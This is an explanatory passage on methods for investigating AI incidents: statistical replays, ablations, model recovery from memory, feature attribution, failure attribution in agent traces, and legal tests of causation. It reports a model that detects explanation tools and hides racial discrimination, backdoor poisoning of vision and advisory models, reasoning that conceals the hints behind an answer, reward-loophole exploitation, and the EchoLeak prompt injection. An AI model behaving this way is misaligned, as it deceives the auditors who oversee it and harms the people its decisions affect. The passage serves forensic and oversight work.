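Without a repeatable server, an investigator has to run the case many times and count how often the relevant content appears, however it is worded. In the Feynman experiment, no answer appeared word for word in more than 7.8% of runs, but almost every run gave Queens as the birthplace. For the mortgage chatbot, the investigator should count how often it recommends the two-year tracker.

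Suppose the disputed output never appears in n runs. If its true probability is p, the chance of seeing it in none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A hundred runs without a recurrence are therefore compatible with a probability of up to 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%. If the chatbot answers 10,000 such questions a day, 0.3% would still mean 30 customers a day.

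A replay can easily miss a rare output, such as the eight answers that gave "New York City" as the birthplace. These occurred at a rate of 0.8%, so an investigator who ran the model 100 times would have a 45% chance of seeing none. The investigator would need 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the conditions match those of the incident. Because server load affects the output, 300 runs at three in the morning may be a poor guide to a busy afternoon, so it is better to spread them over several days. When an output never recurs, either it was rare or something about the system has changed. Suppose an investigator initially considers two possibilities equally likely: the replay faithfully restores the original conditions and the output has a 2% chance on each run, or a change has made the output impossible. A hundred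 runs without a recurrence would raise the probability of a change to 88%. The investigator should then look for what is missing from the replay before concluding that the customer was unlucky.

### Changing one thing at a time

Once the output recurs often enough to count, the investigator can change one suspected cause, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the rate changes. Here are invented results for the mortgage chatbot, with 200 runs in each row:

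| Change | Runs that recommend the tracker | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| None (the case as recorded) | 164 (82%) | The output is typical, not a fluke |
| Input: "my contract ends in June" becomes "my job is permanent" | 170 (85%) | No clear effect |
| Retrieved document: version 8 of the product sheet replaces version 7 | 6 (3%) | Large effect |
| Prompt: without "recommend one product" | 96 (48%) | Moderate effect |
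| Model: the previous version | 158 (79%) | No clear effect |

With 200 runs in each row and rates near 80%, chance can produce a gap of about 7.5 percentage points between two rows. The small differences for the input and the model could therefore be due to chance, but the other two differences are far too large for that. Most of the recommendations would not have occurred without the outdated sheet, and the instruction to name a single product made them more likely.

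The customer's contract made no difference with the old sheet because that sheet did not exclude people on fixed-term contracts, so this result does not show that the model ignores employment. The contract probably does make a difference with the new sheet, which the investigator can check by combining version 8 with a permanent job. Testing all combinations of four changes takes 16 sets of runs, or 3,200 runs at 200 per set. That is practical for a chatbot but may not be for an agent that works for hours.

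Removing one thing at a time can also miss a cause that has a backup. If the store contained two outdated sheets that both favoured the tracker, removing either one would leave the recommendation in place, so neither sheet would seem to matter. Removing both would show their effect.

The advisory firm in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case added the suspicious document to a clean system and found that it did not reproduce the steering, so the document alone was not sufficient. It might still have been necessary, for example if the poisoned model steered clients only when that document was present. To find out, the firm would have to remove the document from the original setup and leave the rest in place. An investigator should run both tests, because the first checks whether a suspected cause is sufficient and the second whether it is necessary.

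Sometimes the service does not let an investigator change only one part of a request. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, returns an error if a request changes the instructions or an earlier message but includes reasoning the model produced later in the conversation. An investigator testing a different instruction would have to remove that reasoning too, so either change could explain a different output. To separate the two effects, the investigator can compare the result with a run that uses the original instruction and has the same reasoning removed.

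Each test of a fixed scoring model takes only one run. For example, an investigator enters the sepsis patient's correct lactate value, and the score rises sharply.

### Recovering a model from memory

To replay a failure, investigators need the model that failed, and sometimes the only copy is inside the machine. This is a particular problem for models that keep learning after sale. If a car's sign-reading model has adapted to the roads the car drives on, it no longer matches the manufacturer's original.

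*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that recovers such a model from a copy of the machine's memory. The tool finds the software object that represents the model, follows its links to the blocks of weights in main memory and on the graphics chip, and discards leftover or corrupted blocks. It then loads the weights into a working model on the investigator's computer. It recovered all 30 models in the test, the largest with about 95 million weights, and each copy was exactly as accurate as the original.

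They also simulated an attack in which someone slowly feeds altered pictures to a car's model until a small mark on any sign makes the model read that sign as a speed limit. A standard test of the recovered weights detected the planted weakness in every poisoned model, with four false alarms about stop signs or image backgrounds. A black-box test, which used only inputs and outputs, detected none and took about two days per model instead of an hour and a half. The comparison involved only one tool of each type, so it gives a measured example of how much access can matter but doesn't prove that black-box tests always fail.

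Finding a planted weakness doesn't prove that it caused the crash. The investigator would also photograph the signs near the scene and run the pictures through the recovered model. If one of the pictures triggered the misreading, and the car's log recorded the same misreading seconds before the impact, the case would be much stronger.

Weights are not always enough to run a model, because developers often add their own code. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Zen*, therefore recover the code from memory too. Their tool compares an unknown model with a library of public ones, finds the closest match, and adds the missing code to that match. In an example with a drone, only 342 of the 59,054 functions in memory belonged to the model. The tool recognised it as a modified version of YOLOv5, a public model that detects objects in images, and found eight added functions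 and three altered ones. The tool worked on all 21 models tested, including Llama 3.

Both tools require the model to run on a common software framework, and both need a complete, uncorrupted copy of the memory made while the model is still loaded. They suit cars, drones and other devices that investigators can seize, but not a model on a provider's remote servers. Sealed processors can certify which model gave an answer, but they also make the model's memory harder to copy. A regulator that requires these processors should therefore also require the provider to preserve the model.

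### Feature attribution

When replays are impractical, or there are too many possible causes to test, investigators often turn to tools that assign each input a share of the output. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The share of input i is its average effect over every order in which the inputs could join:

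φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the model's average output when it has the patient's values for the inputs in S only.

Suppose a sepsis score has only two inputs, lactate and temperature, and the average patient scores 20. The score falls to 14 with the woman's lactate alone, to 19 with her temperature alone, and to 12 with both. Lactate lowers the score by 6 if it is added first and by 7 if it is added second, so its share is the average, −6.5. Temperature's share is the average of −1 and −2, or −1.5. The two shares add up to the full 8-point difference between her score and the average patient's.

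How much a factor contributes to a model's output depends on the comparison group. In a simple model that adds 0.2 points per year of age, being 67 contributes +3.4 points if the patients in the comparison group average 50 years old, and −1.6 if they average 75. Both figures are correct, and a provider or claimant could choose the one that suits them. An investigator should ask which comparison group was used before interpreting the figures.

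Common versions of SHAP also fill in missing inputs with values from other people, which can create impossible patients. The model's output for them may be meaningless, but it still goes into the average. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but switched to a harmless rule when they detected the artificial records that the explanation tools generate. The tools could then attribute the decisions to a harmless feature instead of race. The model's supplier has to create this deception deliberately, so it matters most when the provider under investigation controls the model that investigators test.

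Even an accurate SHAP chart shows only how the model used its inputs, so it can't show whether a low lactate value is a mistake. It gives the investigator a reason to check that value first. Rerunning the model with a different lactate value then directly tests whether it affected the output.

### Training data and the inside of the model

Provider staff can go further back and ask which training examples led to the output. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer the question but is far too expensive, so they use approximations. One of these, the influence function, estimates how giving slightly more weight to a training example z would change the model's loss (its error) on the disputed case:

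influence(z) = −∇L(case)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and H describes how the average training loss curves around the current weights. A large negative value means the example made the disputed output more likely. The formula is already an approximation, and for a model with billions of weights H must be approximated too, because nobody can compute it exactly.

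Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such methods give indications, not automatic proof, because they are sensitive to assumptions and difficult for outsiders to reproduce. Yet in their own example, the provider's high-confidence finding rests on training-data attribution. The provider could justify that confidence by fine-tuning the original model again without the suspect examples and replaying the clients' conversations. It should also fine-tune a second version with an equal number of random examples removed instead, to check whether retraining alone changes the output. If the steering disappears only in the first version, the suspect examples caused it.

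A probe is a small program trained to detect a concept, such as a fraudulent product, in the pattern of numbers inside a model. It can show that the information was present, but the model may not have used it. Activation patching tests whether it did. Researchers run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If it does, that part of the model carried information that affected the output. However, the copied activity may create a state that never occurs in normal use, and a court can't determine who put the information there just from knowing which layer carried it.

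### The model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

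In a further experiment, researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit it almost every time but, in most settings, mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. The models date from early 2025, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The method is still useful because it changes the input and checks whether the model's stated reasons reflect the change. An investigator can do the same with a disputed case.

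If the model's reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor played no part. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a misleading document influenced an answer, and the reasoning mentions such influences 25% of the time when they are present and never when they are absent. Finding no mention of the document would lower the probability only to 43%. A mention is more informative, since it gives the investigator a specific cause to test.

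Investigators may not have the text of the model's original reasoning. With Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic omits the reasoning from the response unless the developer asks for a summary, which leaves out details. A deployer that didn't request a summary will have no reasoning to examine. Asking the model afterwards why it gave an answer doesn't recover the reasoning, because the model has no record of the calculation that produced the answer. It reads the transcript and writes a plausible explanation in a new run, much as an outsider would.

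### Which methods test a cause?

Investigators test a suspected cause by changing it, keeping the rest of the system the same and checking whether the output changes. Other methods help them decide what to change.

| Method | Access needed | Tests a cause or suggests one? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with one change | Logs and a working copy of the system | Tests |
| Retraining without suspect data | Training data and the means to retrain | Tests |
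| Activation patching | Weights | Tests which part of the model mattered |
| Exact replay, no change | Logs and a working copy of the system | Suggests: shows whether the record is complete |
| SHAP and similar tools | Ability to run the model on many altered inputs | Suggests |
| Influence functions | Weights and training data | Suggests |
| Probes | Weights | Suggests |
| Stated reasoning | The text, if anyone kept it | Suggests |

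A replay with one change is the strongest test in the table that doesn't need the provider's weights. A hospital or bank can run one itself if it has kept its inputs, documents and instructions and can still access the same version of the model. A claimant who has only the final answer has to rely on whatever tests the deployer or provider chooses to run.

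## Which step went wrong when an AI agent acted over many steps?

An AI agent produces many outputs before anyone is harmed, and each one becomes part of the input to the next. An investigator who replays only the last step may learn only that it followed from the step before. The trace, which records the agent's messages, tool calls and results in order, can run to more than a hundred steps, so the investigator first has to work out which steps to examine.

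### A refused insurance claim

Suppose a British insurer uses an agent to handle household damage claims. A customer reports that a pipe burst on 3 April 2026 and writes the date as 03/04/2026. Her old policy excluded burst pipes, but the one that replaced it on 1 April covers them. The insurer should pay, but the agent refuses the claim.

| Step | What the agent did | Was it a mistake? | Would correcting it alone have led to payment? |
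|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the form and recorded the date as 4 March | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Retrieved the policy in force on 4 March | Not given that date | – |
| 3 | Requested the plumber's report under a wrong file number, got an error message, and succeeded on the second try | Yes, but the agent recovered | No |
| 4 | Compared the claim with the old policy and decided to refuse it | Not given that policy | – |
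| 5 | Checked the decision against all the documents and approved it, although the plumber's report gave the date as "3 April" | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Sent the refusal letter | Not given that approval | – |

The customer sees only the letter. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "final failure symptom" for the point at which a failure becomes visible. Here, that point comes five steps after the first mistake. Steps 2, 4 and 6 pass the wrong date along without adding a mistake, so each would look correct if examined alone. Step 3 made no difference to the claim, although it looks worst in the log because it left an error message.

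### The decisive error

The usual target of the search is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The decisive error is at step

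t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

In the insurance case, steps 1 and 5 both meet the condition, and the rule picks step 1 because it came first.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule and look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later step is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, they attribute the failure to that step. Under their rule the decisive error is at step 5, because the mistake could still have been corrected until then. The insurer's engineers would examine the code that reads dates under the first rule and the final check under the second. Both need repair, so a finding that names one step should also state the rule used to choose it.

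The formal definition is also unclear about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the wrong file number at step 3 decisive as well, because correcting it would also bring a flawless check at step 5. The table above uses a stricter test, which corrects only one step and then lets the agent carry on as it normally would.

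The stricter test can miss mistakes that overlap, like the two outdated product sheets in the mortgage case. If the agent had also wrongly decided at step 4 that the policy never covers wooden floors, correcting either mistake alone would still end in a refusal, so neither would count as decisive.

*DCFA* (2026) argues for focusing on the decisive error because that is the most useful place to make a repair. This is a good reason for a developer, but an investigator looking for what else could hurt the next customer also needs to examine the other mistakes, including those the agent recovered from.

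### Why the agent made the mistake

Knowing that step 1 went wrong doesn't explain why the agent misread the date. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to each job: how the user defined the task, which tools were available and what information the agent had. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed its inputs, understood them, chose a course of action or carried it out. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to classify observable behaviour, without assuming that agents think as humans do.

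| Group | Possible cause in the insurance case | Information that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The system prompt never specified that dates put the day first | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation and change logs |
| Contextual | The form allowed an ambiguous date | The customer's input, the documents retrieved, and records of each tool's version, state and errors |
| Cognitive | The agent saw the British address but did not connect it with the date format | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

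All three explanations can be true at once, and then the provider could add a line to the system prompt and the insurer could redesign the form. The boundaries between the groups are loose, and Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to choose whichever group helps them find a fix. Reasoning traces help test explanations in all three groups, although a model's stated reasoning can omit what influenced it.

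Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask. The report should identify the exact model and system version, the settings and the tools, and include the logs with sensitive parts removed. Developers and deployers should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps. They should also keep a change log for each version and a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. For the insurer, the record of tool states includes what the policy database contained on the day.

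They recommend keeping full logs for a default period, and longer for riskier work such as helping users with financial decisions. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered agreements to store nothing for approved customers. If the insurer relied on such a provider's copy, the trace could be gone by the time a customer complained six weeks later.

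EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. Using public information, Ezell and colleagues could suggest a cause in each group, but they couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs and reasoning traces, which Microsoft had not published. Outsiders can do this work when they get the records, as the evaluator METR did in August 2026 when it reconstructed an incident involving OpenAI agents.

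### Asking another model to find the step

Companies produce far more traces than people can read, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems, which combine agents such as a planner and a web searcher. For each run, experts labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it made the decisive error. The runs have up to 130 steps, though some have 10 or fewer.

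GPT-4o then judged the logs in three ways. In the first, it read the whole trace and named the agent and the step. In the second, it read the trace one step at a time and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. In the third, it decided which half of the trace contained the mistake, then halved that part again until one step was left. These are the averages of tests with and without the correct answer to the task:

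| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Halving | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |

A judge that reads the whole trace can see how the run ended, which helps it identify the agent at fault, but it often misses the exact step when the trace is long. A judge that goes step by step must accept or reject each step before seeing its consequences. In the insurance case, it might accept "4 March" at step 1 and stop at the error message in step 3. Repeatedly halving the log turns one hard question into several, and a single wrong answer discards the half that contains the mistake. A log of 128 steps takes seven answers, so if each were right 90% of the time, the search would reach the right step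 only 48% of the time.

Combining two methods helped a little: GPT-4o found the faulty step in 12% of the long logs when it first read the whole log to pick the agent at fault and then checked only that agent's steps. This required processing almost nine times as much text as a single reading. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three basic methods had close to zero accuracy.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra found the faulty step in 52% of the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 named the agent at fault in 82% of the long logs. The long-log scores all match whole numbers out of 28, which suggests that the test used only 28 long logs and that each one changes a score by almost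 four points. The study did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current result may be higher.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activity of small models contained more information about the failing step than their answers did. They trained probes on the activity of seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. When asked, the largest, Qwen 7B, named the right step in at most 14% of the short logs, but a probe of its activity found the step in 48%. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that focused on the failing step and the parts that wrote the answer, which raised the accuracy of Qwen's answers to 30%. Some of the gap between the probes and the prompted model may arise because only the probes were trained on labelled failures. The method also requires access to the weights of the model that judges the logs,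 though not to those of the agent under investigation.

### What the judge gets to see

Some of the low scores came from missing evidence. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that even developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of its cases. In the insurance case, a log of outputs would contain "date of loss: 4 March" but not the form, so nobody could tell whether the agent had misread the date or the customer had written the wrong date.

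Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs and system settings. A judge that could search the trace identified the step that went wrong in 30% of cases when it had the full record and 17% when it had only the outputs. Its accuracy in naming the agent responsible fell less, from 66% to 54%. In one system, Magentic-One, the judge found 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. This is a serious weakness because most of that system's decisive errors came early, when the lead agent was planning the work.

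In another benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the judge must find every error in a trace instead of the decisive one. Experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces of research and programming tasks. Some traces were too long for any model to read at once, and the longest contained more than 7 million tokens. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the place and the type of error right 18% of the time on research tasks and 5% on programming tasks.

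Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, judged each step separately and added a second review of the agent's overall plan and use of tools. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 62% of the errors it flagged on research tasks and 64% on programming tasks matched the experts' findings in both place and type, compared with 15% and 1% when the same model read whole traces.

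Those percentages count only the errors the judge flagged, so a judge that flagged one real error and missed five others would score 100%. On a measure that also penalises missed errors, but checks only the type of each error, the new method scored 0.55 on research tasks, compared with 0.43 for reading the whole trace. This is still an improvement, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, the evaluation company that developed the method.

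Judging each step separately suits a search for all errors, since many of them are visible within one step. But whether an error was decisive depends on what happened afterwards. On TraceElephant, reading the whole trace found the decisive step in 28% of cases, compared with 17% for going step by step.

Models are better at identifying the type of a failure than where it occurred. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the result. The mistake at step 5 belongs under the third. Human experts who applied these types scored 0.88 for agreement with each other, and an AI judge scored 0.77 for agreement with the humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The data released with the paper cover more than 1,600 traces from seven software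 frameworks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used a finer set of labels and found that models could sometimes recognise broad categories, but struggled to tie a failure to a particular turn or to judge whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

Imperfect judges can still be useful across many cases. On the long logs in Who&When, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. An insurer with 500 disputed refusals could use such a count to decide which part of its system to repair first, but not to explain what happened to any one customer's claim.

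### When experts disagree

Human experts also find this work slow and uncertain. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion. Before discussion, the experts who labelled TraceElephant scored 0.72 for agreement on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, again on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Disagreement was wider in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different views of how the agents should have done the job. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another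 would accept an attempt to write code.

Benchmarks that accept only one correct answer make AI judges look worse than they are, according to In and colleagues. They ran each judge several times and compared its ranking of suspect steps with experts' ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs, while random choices scored 0.13. A combination of three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, raised the best score to 0.50.

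Their criticism is fair, because a judge that picks step 5 in the insurance case would be wrong under one rule and right under another. But their experts could mark as many steps as they liked and did not have to identify the earliest decisive one, so some of the disagreement may exist only because one expert marked more steps than the others. A match between the judge and the experts' ranking is also weaker evidence than a test of what caused the failure, because it shows only that their opinions are similar.

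### Re-running from an edited step

An investigator can test a suspected step by restoring the system to that point, correcting that step's output and letting the agent continue. In the insurance case, the investigator would change "4 March" to "3 April" and see whether the agent pays. Because agents can behave differently on each run, the investigator should repeat the test and compare the results with uncorrected runs from the same point.

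Suppose the agent pays the claim in 18 of 20 runs with the date corrected, and in 3 of 20 when it reads the form again without the correction. The misread date then explains most of the refusals. If it instead pays in 17 of the 20 uncorrected runs, it usually reads the date correctly and the customer was unlucky. Her claim still went wrong at step 1, but the insurer would need to test many more forms to learn how often the mistake occurs.

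*DoVer* (2025) automates this approach. It proposes an explanation for a failure, edits the messages at the suspected step, and runs the agents again to see whether the change helps. It confirmed or ruled out most of the explanations it tested. The tests covered web research and mathematics problems with two families of models, and AI judges made some of the assessments. On TraceElephant, adding re-runs raised the share of correctly identified steps only from 30% to 33%. Chen and colleagues mostly re-ran single steps, so longer re-runs might help more. Re-running also tests only steps that are already suspected, so it misses any early steps the judge overlooks.

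The method depends on an environment that the investigator can restore. *DoVer* needs detailed logs and software that can save the system's state and restart from it, which many deployed agents lack. The insurer's policy database may also have changed since April. Recorded tool results can replace live ones only while the agent makes the same requests as before. Once it has the right date, the agent may ask the customer for photographs it never requested in the original run. The log contains no reply to that request, so the investigator has to supply one, and the test result depends partly on evidence that did not exist at the time.

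## Did the output change the human decision?

An investigator can rerun an AI agent from an earlier step, but can't do that with a doctor. In the sepsis case, the doctor now knows that the woman went into septic shock, so nobody can recreate the doctor's state of mind on seeing a green score of 12 and sending her home. To judge whether the doctor would have kept her in hospital without the score, the investigator first has to decide what counts as a cause, then examine records of this decision and what doctors do in similar cases.

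### The but-for test

The European Commission's draft guidance applies the but-for test to serious incidents. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in claims for civil wrongs. If the woman's confusion had worried the doctor and the score of 12 then reassured the doctor, the score was a but-for cause of the discharge, because without it she would have stayed in hospital.

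The result depends on whether the investigator compares what happened with the doctor seeing no score, as would have happened without the program, or a high score, as would have happened without the unit mistake. Suppose the doctor thought the woman was dehydrated and would have sent her home without a score, but would have called a specialist on seeing a red 70. The unit mistake then caused the discharge, even though the doctor would also have sent her home if the hospital had never bought the program. The Commission's version removes only the incident or malfunction, so for a malfunction the natural comparison is with a correct score. A hospital deciding whether to keep the program also needs to know what its doctors would do with no score at all.

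### When either of two causes would have been enough

Suppose the triage nurse had written "probably dehydrated, fit to go home", and either the note or the score alone would have led the doctor to discharge the woman. As with the two outdated product sheets in the mortgage case, removing either one would not have changed the decision. Under the but-for test, neither the note nor the score caused the discharge, although the doctor had no other reason for it.

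The legal scholars Hart and Honoré, and later Wright, addressed this problem with the NESS test. A factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, which is a set of actual events that together were enough to produce the outcome. The green score of 12 and the doctor's reading of it form one such set. Without the score, the rest of the set is not enough, so the score is a cause. The note is a cause for the same reason.

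Halpern and Judea Pearl reach the same answer with equations. Let S be 1 if the screen shows a low score, N be 1 if the note is reassuring, and D be 1 if the doctor discharges the patient. Then

D = max(S, N).

When S and N are both 1, changing either one alone leaves D at 1. Halpern and Pearl let the investigator change other facts too, then test whether the outcome depends on the factor in question. If N is set to 0, D equals S, so the score S counts as a cause of D.

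They also limit which changes are allowed, and the limits matter when one cause acts before the other. Suppose the doctor read the note and signed the discharge at 15:08, then opened the score at 15:11. The score alone would have been enough to prompt the discharge, but it can't have caused it, because the doctor had already signed.

The NESS test has trouble here because it doesn't define "sufficient". Halpern gives the example of a woman who drinks poisoned tea but dies from a gunshot before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, so the poison passes the test as a cause. Wright answers that sufficiency also requires her to be alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that one could keep adding conditions, such as the absence of an antidote, without knowing where to stop.

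Halpern and Pearl's approach adds variables for the intermediate steps. Let A be 1 if the doctor acts on the note, and let B be 1 if the doctor acts on the score, which can happen only if the doctor hasn't already acted on the note. Then D = max(A, B), and in this case A was 1 and B was 0. The score counts as a cause only if the discharge would still have followed without the note when B is held at its actual value. It would not have, because that value was 0. The note counts as a cause because, with B held at 0, removing the note would have prevented the discharge.

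If the investigator leaves A and B out of the equations, the score counts as a cause again. Halpern sees this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people then argue about which model fits the facts. Here they would argue about whether the doctor acted before reading the score, which the hospital's access logs may settle.

| Situation | But-for | NESS | Halpern and Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
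| The doctor was worried and the score ended the worry | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| The score and the doctor's own diagnosis were each enough | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| The doctor signed the discharge before opening the score | Not a cause | Depends on the meaning of "sufficient" | Not a cause |
| The doctor read the score but gives such scores no weight | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

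A doctor who would have made the same mistake without the AI system could belong in any of the last three rows, so knowing that the doctor would have discharged the patient anyway doesn't settle whether the score was a cause. An investigator should state which test the finding uses, since each test is open to dispute. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) calls Halpern and Pearl's account by far the most influential, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on it and several revisions by Halpern and Pearl themselves.

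Halpern also grades causes by their degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. The score's responsibility is 1 if it alone decided the matter, 1/2 if the note was also enough, and 1/3 if the doctor's own diagnosis was enough as well. This grade does not measure negligence. Halpern calculates blame by averaging responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible, or should have. A doctor with no reason to doubt the lactate value may therefore deserve little blame, even if the discharge decided the outcome.

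### The probability that the score was necessary

Often no record can show which row of the table applies, and the investigator has to estimate from other patients. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity, PN, as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did occur. If the groups with and without the factor are comparable,

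PN ≥ [P(outcome with factor) − P(outcome without factor)] ÷ P(outcome with factor).

Suppose doctors discharge 60% of comparable patients when the screen shows a false low-risk score and 24% when it shows no score. Out of 100 patients with a false score, 60 go home. At most 24 of those 60 would have gone home without the score, so the probability that the score was necessary for one of these discharges is at least (60 − 24) ÷ 60 = 0.60.

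The figure of 0.60 is a minimum because it assumes that a low score never prevents a discharge. But a doctor who distrusts the program might see an implausible green 12 and order more tests instead of discharging the patient. If the score prevented 10 of the 24 discharges that would have happened without it, only 14 of the 60 patients would have gone home anyway, and the probability of necessity would be 46/60, or 0.77. If it prevented all 24, the probability would be 1.

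The calculation fails if the groups are not comparable. For example, staff may open the score mainly for patients who already look well enough to leave, and who would have gone home more often than the others anyway. If 48% of them would have gone home without a score, the minimum falls from 0.60 to 0.20. Small samples also make the minimum uncertain. With 100 patients in each group, chance alone could put it anywhere between about 0.41 and 0.73.

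Even a sound group rate may not fit the patient under investigation. Suppose half the patients are confused, as the woman was, and half are alert:

| Patients | Discharged with a false low score | Discharged with no score | Minimum PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 30% | 3% | 0.90 |
| Alert | 90% | 45% | 0.50 |
| All | 60% | 24% | 0.60 |

Doctors rarely send a confused patient home without some reassurance, so the score is much more likely to have been necessary in her case than the overall figure suggests. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) proves that such patient characteristics can narrow the possible range for this probability, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does the same with partial knowledge of how the causes are connected. But each added characteristic leaves fewer patients to compare, and a group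 of confused 67-year-olds seen by the same doctor in the late afternoon might contain only three people.

People who choose to use something may also differ from those who use it in a trial. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who take the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't, so the formula gives a minimum of only 0.125. Among patients who choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of those die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of the rest. The overall death rate is then 15 in 1,000, which is one more than the trial predicts if nobody took the drug. Deaths among the drug's users also make up one in 1,000 of the whole population, so the drug must have been necessary for all of those deaths. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers, but the same thing could happen with a score that doctors can open or ignore. Showing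 the score to every doctor in a trial may reveal little about how it affects those who choose to open it.

### A trial of risk scores at bail hearings

Researchers can make the groups comparable by showing the output in randomly chosen cases. They did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to predict whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns its scores into a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The program produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in those chosen at random.

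*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 hearings. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases in which the judge saw it and 69.9% of those in which the judge did not. An audit that counted only agreement would therefore mostly count decisions that would have matched the recommendation anyway.

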